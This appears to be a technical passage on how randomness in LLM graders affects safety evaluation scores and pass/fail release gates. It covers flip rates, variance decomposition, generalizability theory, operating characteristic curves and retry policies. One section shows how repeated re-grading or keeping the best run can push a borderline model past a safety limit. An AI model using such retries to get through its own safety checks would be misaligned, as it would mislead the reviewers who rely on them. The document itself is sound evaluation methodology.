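Claude Haiku changed only 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, but the set of models in its top five differed in at least 36% of run pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place. A release decision could also change between runs if a model's defect rate were that close to the release limit.

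Yagubyan tested close comparisons, using 29 questions that each had two answers averaging more than 9 out of 10 when graded separately. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The minority share, meaning the percentage of runs that differed from the most common verdict, had a mean of 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other. For each grader, eight questions had a minority share above 20%. The verdict never changed on eight questions for one grader and ten for the other. The highest minority share was 56%, which is possible because "tie" was a third option.

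Yagubyan takes the average minority share to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a re-run, but the actual rate of change is higher than that share. The study also describes minority verdicts as incorrect, although the majority verdict may be wrong.

At temperature zero, the average share of runs that gave the less common verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This is better evidence about temperature than a comparison between studies, because the graders and questions stayed the same. Yagubyan used only ten runs per question at temperature zero, which tends to lower this share, but that can explain only a small part of the fall. If a grader is equally likely to give either verdict, the less common one makes up an average of 38% of the verdicts over ten runs and 44% over 50.

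The order of the answers is a more serious problem because Yagubyan randomized it from run to run. A grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but it would pick each answer about half the time and so have a minority share near 50%. GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the first position, which won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still had a minority share of 50% on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the service's rounding and batching, but a fixed preference for the first position could produce the same result.

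Ayyagari kept the order the same in every run, so those figures do not have this problem. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari also reversed the order for a whole set of runs. Claude Haiku's flip rate was 2.9% in both orders, and Gemini's was 6.2% in one and 7.6% in the other.

Yagubyan also estimated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. But the 14 steadier questions reached 95% with three runs, while the other 15 needed 15 runs to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

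The coin-toss model explains this gap. Under this model, extra runs quickly settle the verdict only on items the grader already judges fairly consistently. If a grader returns its usual verdict on an item 90% of the time, a majority of three runs will match that verdict in 97% of cases. If it does so only 60% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will match it in 75%.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found much lower consistency in three open models with sampling switched on. The study ran each grader three times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. When the graders had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63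 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they compared two conversations from MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively.

Switching off sampling (greedy decoding) made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen3's balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) averaged 79.4% in a single sampled run and 79.2% without sampling. A majority vote of three sampled runs reached 80.6%. The other two graders showed the same pattern, with gains of 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points from voting. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the randomness hurts performance, but the losses compared with a single sampled run were at most 0.7 points, so the evidence for voting is stronger than the evidence against greedy decoding.

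Newer and larger graders also change some scores. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested how graders judge whether documents are current. The researchers replaced some stored replies by sending the same prompts again, which changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's and none of the smaller Gemma 4's. That is about 1% or less of each model's scores, but only some prompts were repeated, so the rate among those must be higher for the three larger models. The format of most requests to these three had also changed, which may explain some of the differences.

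### The results on one scale

Weng and colleagues, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, and Ayyagari report the chance that two runs disagree. The other figures need to be converted to that measure, and most give only a range.

In Yagubyan's study, how often two runs would disagree depends on how the variation is spread over the questions. If the less common verdict appeared in 13.6% of runs on every question, two runs would disagree about 24% of the time. If some questions were evenly split between verdicts and the rest never changed, the runs would disagree only about 14% of the time. Yagubyan divides the questions into steadier and less steady ones, which lowers the upper limit from 24% to about 22% if ties are rare.

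With two labels, disagreement by chance cannot exceed 50%, so an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagree on at most 0.5 × (1 − 0.79), or about 11%, of the summaries. On MT-Bench, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. In the other 38.7%, two or all three of the run pairs disagreed, so on average two runs gave different verdicts in between 26% and 39% of all cases.

| Study | Graders | Task | Temperature | Flip rate |
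|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, main test | Five | Is the agent's behavior safe? | 0 | 0.7% to 6.8% |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Eleven | Which answer is safer? | 0 | 0% to 5.7% |
| Ayyagari | Four | Which answer is better? | 0 | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Which answer is better? | 0 | about 3% to 6% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | Which answer is better? | 0 | about 9% to 12% |
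| Yagubyan | Both | Which answer is better? | 1 | about 14% to 22% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | Is the summary consistent? | above 0 | at most 11% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B | Is the summary consistent? | above 0 | at most 34% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | Which conversation is better? | above 0 | 26% to 39% |
| Tamba | aisev's grader | Does the answer pass? | 1 | about 50% on the worst item |

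### Why the figures differ

The choice of items can matter as much as the choice of grader. In Ayyagari's pilot, Claude Haiku compared two models from the same Gemini family and had a flip rate of 2.9%. In the full test, it compared ten models with an early version of GPT-4 and had a flip rate of 0.13%. The pilot also used a looser verdict format, which may explain part of the difference.

Scores also vary more between runs when the grader lacks information. Ayyagari had Gemini score answers to MT-Bench's follow-up questions without showing it the first part of the conversation. Scores changed at least once on 17.7% of these items, compared with 11.4% of the opening questions. A safety grader that sees only the last message of a long conversation may be less consistent for the same reason.

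The form of the verdict also affects how often it changes. On MT-Bench, Ayyagari's graders scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a re-run counted as a flip if it changed which of two models scored higher, or if it created or broke a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a flip rate of 14.7% by this measure, compared with 3.6% when it compared answers directly on Arena-Hard. The prompts differed, but separate scoring also made each result depend on two scores, and a one-point change in either could create or break a tie. When Yagubyan's graders scored answers separately at a temperature of 1, repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, which is enough to move an answer across a nearby pass mark.

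Graders apply some criteria less consistently than others. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three graders rate summaries separately on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their ratings of coherence and factual consistency fairly well, but all three graders were unreliable on fluency. A safety team that scores several kinds of harm should therefore expect a different flip rate for each.

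A low flip rate can also be misleading when defects are rare. Suppose a grader marks 5% of answers defective and has a flip rate of 5%. Two runs then both mark an answer defective in only 2.5% of cases, so a second run would confirm only half of the defective verdicts. Marking 5% of answers defective at random in each run would give a flip rate of only 9.5%. This is why Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer alpha to plain agreement. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) likewise combines percent agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another measure that allows for chance. In the medicine suite, where the flip rate is 1.7% and the defect rate is 4.6%, a second run would confirm about 81% of the defective verdicts.

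Most of these graders are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and the little evidence on newer ones does not suggest that the problem disappears as models improve. GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of its family, had a flip rate of 6.3% on safety verdicts, close to that of the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It is also unclear how long reasoning affects stability. Haldar and Hockenmaier's two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, were steadier than Llama on summary consistency and MT-Bench but less steady on fluency. These models also differ in size and training, so a fair test would run one grader on the same safety items with short and long reasoning.

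## How much of the uncertainty in a safety score comes from the grader?

A flip rate describes single verdicts, but a release gate uses an average over hundreds of them. That average also depends on the choice of prompts and on the target model's answers. In a suite of 500 items with a 4% defect rate and 20 borderline answers, the grader's randomness accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the score. The share rises if the team reuses its prompts, and it can be much smaller on tests where defects are common.

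### Three sources of variance

Let X be a prompt drawn at random from all the prompts the team might have written, A the target model's answer to it, and V the grader's verdict, which is 1 for "defective" and 0 for "acceptable". The calculation needs three averages:

- p, as before, is the chance of a defective verdict on this particular answer.
- q is the average of p over all the answers the target model might give to the prompt.
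- θ (theta) is the average of q over all prompts. It is the defect rate the grader would report on an unlimited number of prompts, which may differ from the true rate if the grader is biased.

By the law of total variance, the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its conditional average plus the average of its conditional variance. For a verdict on a given answer, the conditional average is p and the conditional variance is p(1−p), so Var(V) = Var(p) + E[p(1−p)], where E means the average over everything that can vary. Applying the same law to p for a given prompt splits Var(p) in two, which gives:

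Var(V) = Var(q) + E[Var(p | X)] + E[p(1−p)]

Var(q) is the variance from the choice of prompts, E[Var(p | X)] is the variance from the target model's answers, and E[p(1−p)] is the variance from the grader. If the team uses n independent prompts with one answer and one verdict each, the variance of the observed defect rate is Var(V)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and θ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the two-part version of this decomposition that Wang also uses.

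### A suite of 500 items

Suppose the grader never marks 470 of the stored answers defective, always marks 10 defective, and marks each of the other 20 defective half the time. On average, it marks 20 of the 500 answers defective, a rate of 4%.

If the team only re-grades these answers, the 20 borderline items are the sole source of variation. The variance of the count is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24 verdicts, or 0.45 percentage points. With fresh prompts, the variance of one verdict is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and the standard error is the square root of 0.0384/500, or 0.88 points. The grader's part is 5/500 = 0.01 per verdict, which is 26% of 0.0384. (The ratio of 0.45 to 0.88 is about half, but variances add up and standard errors do not.)

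To divide the remaining 74% between prompts and answers, the team needs several answers to each prompt. Suppose 460 prompts always get an acceptable answer, and the other 40 get a clearly acceptable answer a quarter of the time, a borderline one half of the time and a clearly defective one a quarter of the time. On average, this produces the same 470 acceptable, 20 borderline and 10 defective answers. The prompt part is then 0.0184 (48%), and the answer part is 0.01 (26%), the same as the grader's.

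| What the team repeats | What varies | Standard error | Grader's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades the stored answers again | Verdicts | 0.45 points | 100% |
| Collects new answers to the same prompts | Answers and verdicts | 0.63 points | 50% |
| Writes new prompts | Prompts, answers and verdicts | 0.88 points | 26% |

Which row to use depends on what the team wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed set. A team should therefore use 0.63 points to judge whether another run of the same suite would pass, and 0.88 to judge how the model handles similar requests from users,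 who won't restrict themselves to the suite's 500 prompts.

Some published intervals cover only the variation between re-runs. Messing points out that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of problems, and that OpenAI warns this can make the intervals too narrow.

### What the binomial standard error already contains

A verdict is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and Var(V) = θ − θ² = θ(1−θ). This holds however the variance is split among prompts, answers and verdicts. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the binomial standard error, which Miller recommends for yes/no scores. With one independent verdict per prompt, this formula already includes the grader's random noise. Adding a separate term for the grader would count that noise twice and raise the standard error in the example from 0.88 to 0.98 points.

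A more repeatable grader does not make the score more precise if the team still takes one verdict per prompt. Suppose the grader runs at temperature zero and its verdicts on the 20 borderline answers become fixed, ten each way. Re-grading would never change the score, but the standard error with fresh prompts would still be 0.88 points, because the grader's part of the variance would have moved into the parts for prompts and answers.

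Miller argues that lowering the target model's temperature can move variance from within questions to between them without reducing the total. His example is a true/false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4. Wang found this pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the noise came from the choice of questions, and at 0.8 most came from the answers, while the total stayed about the same.

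The grader's share can be calculated from its flip rate. The mean flip rate F is the average of 2p(1−p), so the grader's part of the variance is F/2:

Grader's share = F / (2θ(1−θ))

| Mean flip rate | 5% marked defective | 20% marked defective | 50% marked defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| 2% | 21% | 6% | 4% |
| 5% | 53% | 16% | 10% |

A given flip rate accounts for a much larger share of the variance when defects are rare, because the total variance is then small. The safety graders that Weng and colleagues tested had flip rates of 0.7% to 6.8%. These rates would account for 1% to 14% of the variance if a grader marked half of the items defective, and 7% to 72% if it marked 5% of them defective. A share near 72% is unlikely in practice, since a suite with few defects usually has fewer borderline items than Weng and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous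 test.

### Errors that many items share

The binomial formula assumes that the error on one item is independent of the error on the next. A new grader version or new instructions break that assumption by moving many verdicts in the same direction. If such changes shift the rate with a standard deviation of τ (tau), the total variance is:

θ(1−θ)/n + τ²

If the shift a grader introduces into the measured defect rate has a standard deviation (τ) of 2 percentage points, and the defect rate is 4%, the total standard error is 2.2 points for 500 prompts and 2.0 points for 50,000. The binomial formula, which ignores the grader's shift, gives 0.88 and 0.09 points. For a team that never changes its grader, the shift is a constant bias.

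Changing a grader's instructions can shift a safety score by much more than the sampling error. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a grader's instructions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses with each one. The responses came from six target models answering 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Changing the instructions moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points, and changing only their surface wording moved it by up to 20.1 points. The binomial standard error with 400 prompts is at most 2.5 points.

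Messing tested confidence intervals based on one grader and one wording of the instructions, using 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The intervals were meant to contain the average result over three graders and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 a nominal 95% interval contained that average only 78% of the time. The additional data had narrowed the interval around the result for that one grader and wording.

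Related prompts cause a milder version of the problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. If a safety team writes five variants of each request, its 500 prompts will probably carry less information than 500 unrelated ones.

### Measurements of the prompt part

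Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that public sets of harmful prompts typically contain only 100 to 500 prompts. At a 4% defect rate, 100 prompts give a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

Ayyagari used the bootstrap to separate the effect of the prompts from that of re-running the grader. The bootstrap draws new samples from existing data, with repeats allowed, and Ayyagari used it to recalculate the ranking of ten models 20,000 times. One version resampled only the prompts and averaged the grader's ten runs. Another kept the prompts fixed and drew one grader run for each, and a third varied both. Two neighbors in the ranking counted as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. The table shows how many of the nine neighboring pairs were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard.

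| Grader | Only prompts vary | Only grader runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The grader's randomness alone could make three or four pairs indistinguishable, but the choice of prompts had already made most of them so. It added one more pair when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader and none with the other graders. On AlpacaEval 2, it added none for any of the three graders tested.

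Prompt sampling is clearly the main source of uncertainty here, but the result does not transfer directly to a release gate. The count of pairs is a coarse measure that depends on how close the ten models are. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the "prompt" column includes random variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Win rates are often nearer to 50% than defect rates are, which makes the grader's share of the uncertainty smaller for the same flip rate.

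### Measurements of the answer part

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how often a target model switches between refusing and complying. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled all 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

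These figures overstate the instability of a yes/no score at a single setting. They count any prompt where even one of 20 labels differed, and they mix temperatures. Counting partial answers as compliance lowers the average from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowers it to 11.4%. Across five seeds, the three-way label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

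Some of the label changes came from the grader, which ran at a temperature of 1. To measure the grader's contribution, Larsen compared the labels of answers that were identical character for character. The labels differed in 0.44% of such pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and in 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Qwen ran at temperature zero, 81 prompts changed label, and nine of these had five identical answers. The grader alone must have caused those nine changes, and it probably caused some of the others.

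Larsen's average stability scores imply that two runs at the same temperature gave different labels on roughly 6% to 9% of Llama's prompts and 7% to 10% of Qwen's. If the grader is as consistent on answers that change between runs as on answers that repeat exactly, it accounts for about 5% to 7% of the variance between runs for Llama and 36% to 54% for Qwen. Grader noise measured on one target model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the noise on another's. The grader's real shares may be higher, because answers that repeat exactly are probably often short refusals, which are easy to label.

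Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 of the same answers, from two of the models. It marked 5.6% of them as full compliance, while Claude marked 8.3%. A gate with a 7% limit would have passed these answers with Llama as the grader and failed them with Claude. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category in Larsen's data and the category where Zhang's changes to the instructions had the largest effect, up to 39.6 points. For these requests, both the target model's behavior and the definition of a defect seem unsettled.

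Variation in the models' answers matters most when a gate compares a new version with the previous one on the same prompts. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so much of the variation from questions cancels in the difference between them, while the variation from answers remains. Wang analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of correctness, such as mathematics and programming, and found that answers usually accounted for most of the remaining variation. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of the standard error from the answers.

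These tests have no separate grader component. In a safety test with a model grader, randomness from both the grader and the answers would remain in the difference between versions. In the 500-item example, if both versions have the same q on every prompt, the variance from the prompts cancels completely, and the grader accounts for 50% of the variance of the difference instead of 26%.

### Generalizability theory

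Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating variance components like these. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement, and researchers have long used it for tests with human raters. The theory treats each score as a sample from all the scores that equally acceptable conditions could have produced. A condition that can vary, such as the grader model, the wording of its instructions or the run, is called a facet. A generalizability study, or G-study, collects scores under many combinations of conditions and estimates a variance for each facet and each interaction between facets. A decision study, or D-study, uses these estimates to predict how precise scores would be under other designs.

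In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through an example with simulated scores. Three grader models each score 120 short texts by language learners five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, giving 7,200 scores. Real differences between the texts account for 67.5% of the variance. Disagreement among the graders about which texts are better is the largest source of error, at 9.5%. Run-to-run variation and unexplained error together make up 6.7%.

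A researcher who only re-ran one combination of grader and wording would see excellent consistency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But the dependability coefficient for a single score is only 0.67. This is the variance from real differences between texts divided by the total variance, counting differences in severity between graders and between wordings as error. It suits decisions with a fixed cutoff, where a strict grader can fail a text that a lenient one would pass. The percentages are simulated and don't measure real graders, but they illustrate how a score can be very repeatable and still depend heavily on the choice of grader.

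For a release gate, the quantity of interest is the average over all items, so differences between items count as noise. Messing adapts the theory to this case by dividing each component by the number of conditions that the design averages over. With N items, M graders and R runs, and leaving out the wording of the instructions, the main terms are:

Variance of the average = σ²(items)/N + σ²(graders)/M + σ²(items × graders)/(NM) + σ²(runs)/(NMR)

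The grader term in the variance does not depend on N, the number of items, so adding items cannot reduce it. Messing estimated the variance components using three graders and 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated gradings of the same answer accounted for less than 0.5%.

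That last figure is consistent with the 26% in the 500-item example because Messing's design averages repeat noise over thousands of verdicts, while a gate that grades each answer once averages it over only a few hundred. Messing also asks how the score would vary with other graders, while the example uses one grader throughout. The 43.8% is uncertain because it rests on three graders, although the combined share of the grader-related terms stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader. Such estimates can be very imprecise. In Kishore's simulation with three graders, the 95% interval for the severity component ran from 0.02 to 4.1 around an estimate of 0.08.

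Estimating how much each source contributes to the uncertainty requires repeated measurements. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that with only one result per combination, a real interaction can't be separated from chance. With only one verdict per answer, a team can't tell a clearly defective answer from a borderline one that the grader happened to mark defective.

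A suitable design for the 500 prompts is to collect two answers to each and grade every answer twice, which takes 2,000 verdicts. The team can then calculate the three parts in order:

1. The grader part is half the share of answers whose two verdicts disagree. In the example, 2% disagree on average, which gives 0.01.
2. For the answer part, the team averages the two verdicts on each answer and finds the sample variance between the two averages within each prompt. The mean of these variances is 0.015. Subtracting half the grader part leaves 0.01.
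3. For the prompt part, the team averages all four verdicts on each prompt and finds the variance across prompts, 0.0259. Subtracting half the answer part and a quarter of the grader part leaves 0.0184.

Individual questions give a much more precise estimate of re-run variance than the overall scores from a few runs. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. This imprecision affects studies such as that of Liu and colleagues, who graded identical answers three times and reported very small standard deviations for most models. With only three overall scores, the observed standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time, if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

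No G-study can detect an error that all graders and wordings share. Kishore built one into the simulation by making every grader favor longer texts. This raised the variance that the analysis counted as real differences between texts, and the combined scores still agreed well with human ratings. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between grader and human scores varied with text length.

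## How often does grader noise change a pass into a fail?

Grader noise changes a release decision only when a model's expected score is close to the limit. In those cases, a grader that changes its verdict on 1% of items between runs can reverse the decision 45% of the time. Developers have published very little about how often this happens in real releases, so calculation is the best way to estimate it.

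### From item flips to gate flips

Let P be the probability that a single run of the evaluation passes the gate. If runs are independent, the formula for an item's flip rate also gives the chance that two runs of the gate disagree:

Chance of a gate flip = 2P(1−P)

The chance is highest, at one half, when P is 0.5, and it falls to 2% when P is 0.99.

Suppose a team has stored answers to 300 prompts, and its gate allows at most six defective verdicts, a limit of 2%. The grader always marks four of the answers defective, marks each of another six defective half the time, and never marks the other 290 defective. The expected count is 4 + 3 = 7, one over the limit.

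The model passes if the grader marks at most two of the six evenly split answers as defective. Each of these verdicts is like a fair coin toss, so the six together have 64 equally likely results. One of these has no defective verdicts, six have one and 15 have two, so 22 of the 64 results pass and P is 34%. The chance that two gradings disagree is 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 45%. If the first grading passes, a second will fail 66% of the time. A team that grades the same answers five times has an 87% chance of seeing both a pass and a fail.

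The mean flip rate in this suite is only 1%, because six of the 300 items have a flip rate of 50% and the rest have a flip rate of zero. The same mean flip rate can also produce no gate flips. The next table keeps the six evenly split answers and changes only the number of answers that the grader always marks defective.

| Always marked defective | Expected count | Chance of passing | Chance of a gate flip |
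|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 3% |
| 2 | 5 | 89% | 19% |
| 3 | 6 | 66% | 45% |
| 4 | 7 | 34% | 45% |
| 5 | 8 | 11% | 19% |
| 6 | 9 | 2% | 3% |
| 7 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The chance of a gate flip, where two gradings disagree on pass or fail, depends on how many standard deviations separate the expected count from the limit. Here the standard deviation is the square root of 6 × 0.25, or about 1.2 verdicts. If the count is roughly normally distributed, the chance of a flip is 50% when the expected count is at the limit, 27% when it is one standard deviation away and 4% when it is two away. The medicine suite passes with 20 or fewer defective verdicts. It averages 18.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so it passes about 88% of the time and two gradings disagree about 22% of the time.

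A larger suite makes gate flips from re-grading rarer, unless the expected rate is almost exactly at the limit. Suppose the 300-item example had ten times as many answers of each kind, giving 3,000 items, a limit of 60 and an expected count of 70. The gap between the expected count and the limit grows tenfold, to 10, but the standard deviation grows only about threefold, to 3.9. The model then passes 0.7% of the time, and the chance of a gate flip drops from 45% to 1.3%.

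P is how often the model passes, but whether a pass is a mistake depends on the true defect rate. Suppose people label the ten doubtful or defective answers in the 300-item example and agree with the grader on the four it always marks defective. If two of the other six are also defective, the true count is six, which is within the limit, so the gate wrongly fails the model 66% of the time. If three or more of the six are defective, the model is over the limit and the gate wrongly passes it 34% of the time.

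### The operating characteristic curve

Factories have long faced a similar problem when they accept or reject a large batch of goods after inspecting a sample. The standard tool is the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the true share of defective goods. As NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains, the probability of accepting a batch is the probability that a sample of n items contains at most c defects:

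P = sum from d = 0 to c of [n! / (d!(n−d)!)] × p^d × (1−p)^(n−d)

Here p is the share of defective goods in the batch. The formula applies directly to a release gate if the team writes new prompts for each evaluation and the grader's errors do not shift the average rate. It gives the following values for 300 items with six defects allowed.

| True defect rate | Expected defects | Chance of passing | Chance that two evaluations disagree |
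|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 97% | 6% |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | 83% | 28% |
| 2% | 6 | 61% | 48% |
| 3% | 9 | 20% | 32% |
| 4% | 12 | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 15 | 0.7% | 1% |

The curve of P starts near 100%, falls steeply around the limit and flattens out near zero. An ideal gate's curve would drop vertically at 2%. This gate separates a 1% model from a 4% model quite reliably, but it wrongly fails a 1.5% model 17% of the time and wrongly passes a 3% model 20% of the time. The probabilities of a false fail and a false pass correspond to what quality engineers call the producer's risk (the chance of rejecting a good batch) and the consumer's risk (the chance of accepting a bad one).

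With more prompts, the chance of passing falls more steeply as the defect rate rises. With 3,000 prompts and 60 defects allowed, a model with a 1.5% defect rate passes about 99% of the time, and one with a 3% rate passes less than 0.1% of the time. A model at exactly 2% still passes only about 53% of the time, so two evaluations of it disagree about half the time. Whatever the size of the suite, some models will be close enough to the limit that chance determines whether they pass.

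NIST describes how to choose the sample size n and the maximum number of defects c from two requirements, such as a 95% chance of accepting a batch at one defect rate and a 10% chance at a higher one. A release team can do the same before it writes any prompts. If it cannot test enough items to meet both, it has to accept an uncertain decision over a wider range of defect rates.

The curve includes variation from the choice of prompts and the target model's answers as well as grader noise, so it is usually flatter than the curve for re-grading. A model with an expected count of seven passes 45% of the time with new prompts, compared with 34% when the grader re-marks the stored answers in the example. With new prompts, the count varies more and so falls below the limit more often.

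Grader bias shifts the curve sideways rather than flattening it. Suppose the grader catches every defect but also marks 1% of acceptable answers defective. A model with a true defect rate of 1% then has an expected observed rate of 1.99%, and its chance of passing falls from 97% to 61%.

### Retrying until the model passes

When a gate fails by a single verdict, the obvious response is to run it again. If any pass counts, the chance of passing within k attempts is 1 − (1−P)^k, where P is the chance of passing on a single attempt. In the 300-item example, this chance rises from 34% with one attempt to 72% with three. With more attempts, it approaches 100% for any model that can pass at all.

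Keeping the best run also distorts the recorded score. In the example, a single grading produces seven defective verdicts on average, but the lowest count among three gradings averages six, the most the gate allows. If the team files only its best result, the model will appear to a reviewer to meet the limit.

Retrying individual items can make the gate even easier to pass. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, describes a retry rule for ordinary software tests that are "flaky", meaning they both pass and fail on the same code. Google let developers mark a test so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. The next table applies several retry rules to the 300-item example, assuming all verdicts are independent.

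| Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Grade the suite once | 34% |
| Grade the suite three times and accept any pass | 72% |
| Grade the suite ten times and accept any pass | 98.5% |
| Re-grade each defective item once and count it only if it is defective again | 83% |
| Count an item only after three defective verdicts in a row | 97% |

The three-in-a-row rule is so lenient because an evenly split item still counts as defective only one time in eight, which lowers the expected count from 7 to 4.75. A worse model, with six answers always marked defective and six evenly split, has an expected count of nine and passes a single grading 2% of the time. It passes 45% of the time under the three-in-a-row rule, but would have less than a 5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts at the whole suite.

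Accepting a single pass is reasonable for software tests, since a test may fail because a network connection dropped while the code was correct. But when safety verdicts on the same answer split evenly, the answer may be borderline under the safety rule. Accepting a single pass then decides every such case in favor of release.

Micco reports that counting a test as failed only after three failed runs causes problems even for ordinary software. A broken 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to register as a failure, and the option encourages developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests. Some developers dismissed a failure as noise and later found that their code had caused it.

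The opposite policy is to repeat the evaluation only after a pass and require every run to pass, which makes wrong passes less common and wrong fails more common. With three required passes, the 300-item example would have a 4% chance of release, and the chance for a model with an expected count of five would fall from 89% to 71%. The retry policy therefore affects how strict the gate is as much as the numerical limit does. At temperature zero, repeated verdicts may be nearly identical, and retries would then change little under either policy.

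### Gates with many checks

A release gate often requires a model to pass several checks. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, the model passes all of them 36% of the time (0.95^20). If those failures come only from run-to-run noise, two runs of the whole gate disagree 46% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two runs of a single check.

This can happen even with well-designed checks. A model with a true defect rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, passes the 300-item gate 97% of the time. If the team applies a gate with the same size and permitted rate to each of 20 kinds of harm, and the model has a 1% defect rate in each, it passes all 20 only 51% of the time.

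Public safety benchmarks also report results by category. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the AILuminate benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to specialized advice. A group of specially trained models judges the answers, and the tested model gets a grade overall and for each category, on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. If a customer required a minimum grade in all 12 categories, and a suitable model had an independent 5% chance of failing each one, the model would qualify only 54% of the time. Noise can also change a grade at any of the scale's four boundaries, whereas a pass/fail test has only one.

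Micco writes that an average Google project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before release. About 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, so roughly 15 tests were likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the changes from pass to fail. These figures are ten years old and come from conventional tests without model graders, but the same arithmetic applies when a release requires every model-graded check to pass.

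If the team re-grades stored answers without generating new ones, only the part of the 5% that comes from the grader's randomness can flip the result. The rest makes the gate wrong in the same way on every run.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

Checks are rarely independent. Two tests of medical advice may contain similar prompts, and a lenient grader used for every test will inflate all the scores. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how this correlation affects a gate that screens many candidate models. Its results are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured in real release pipelines.

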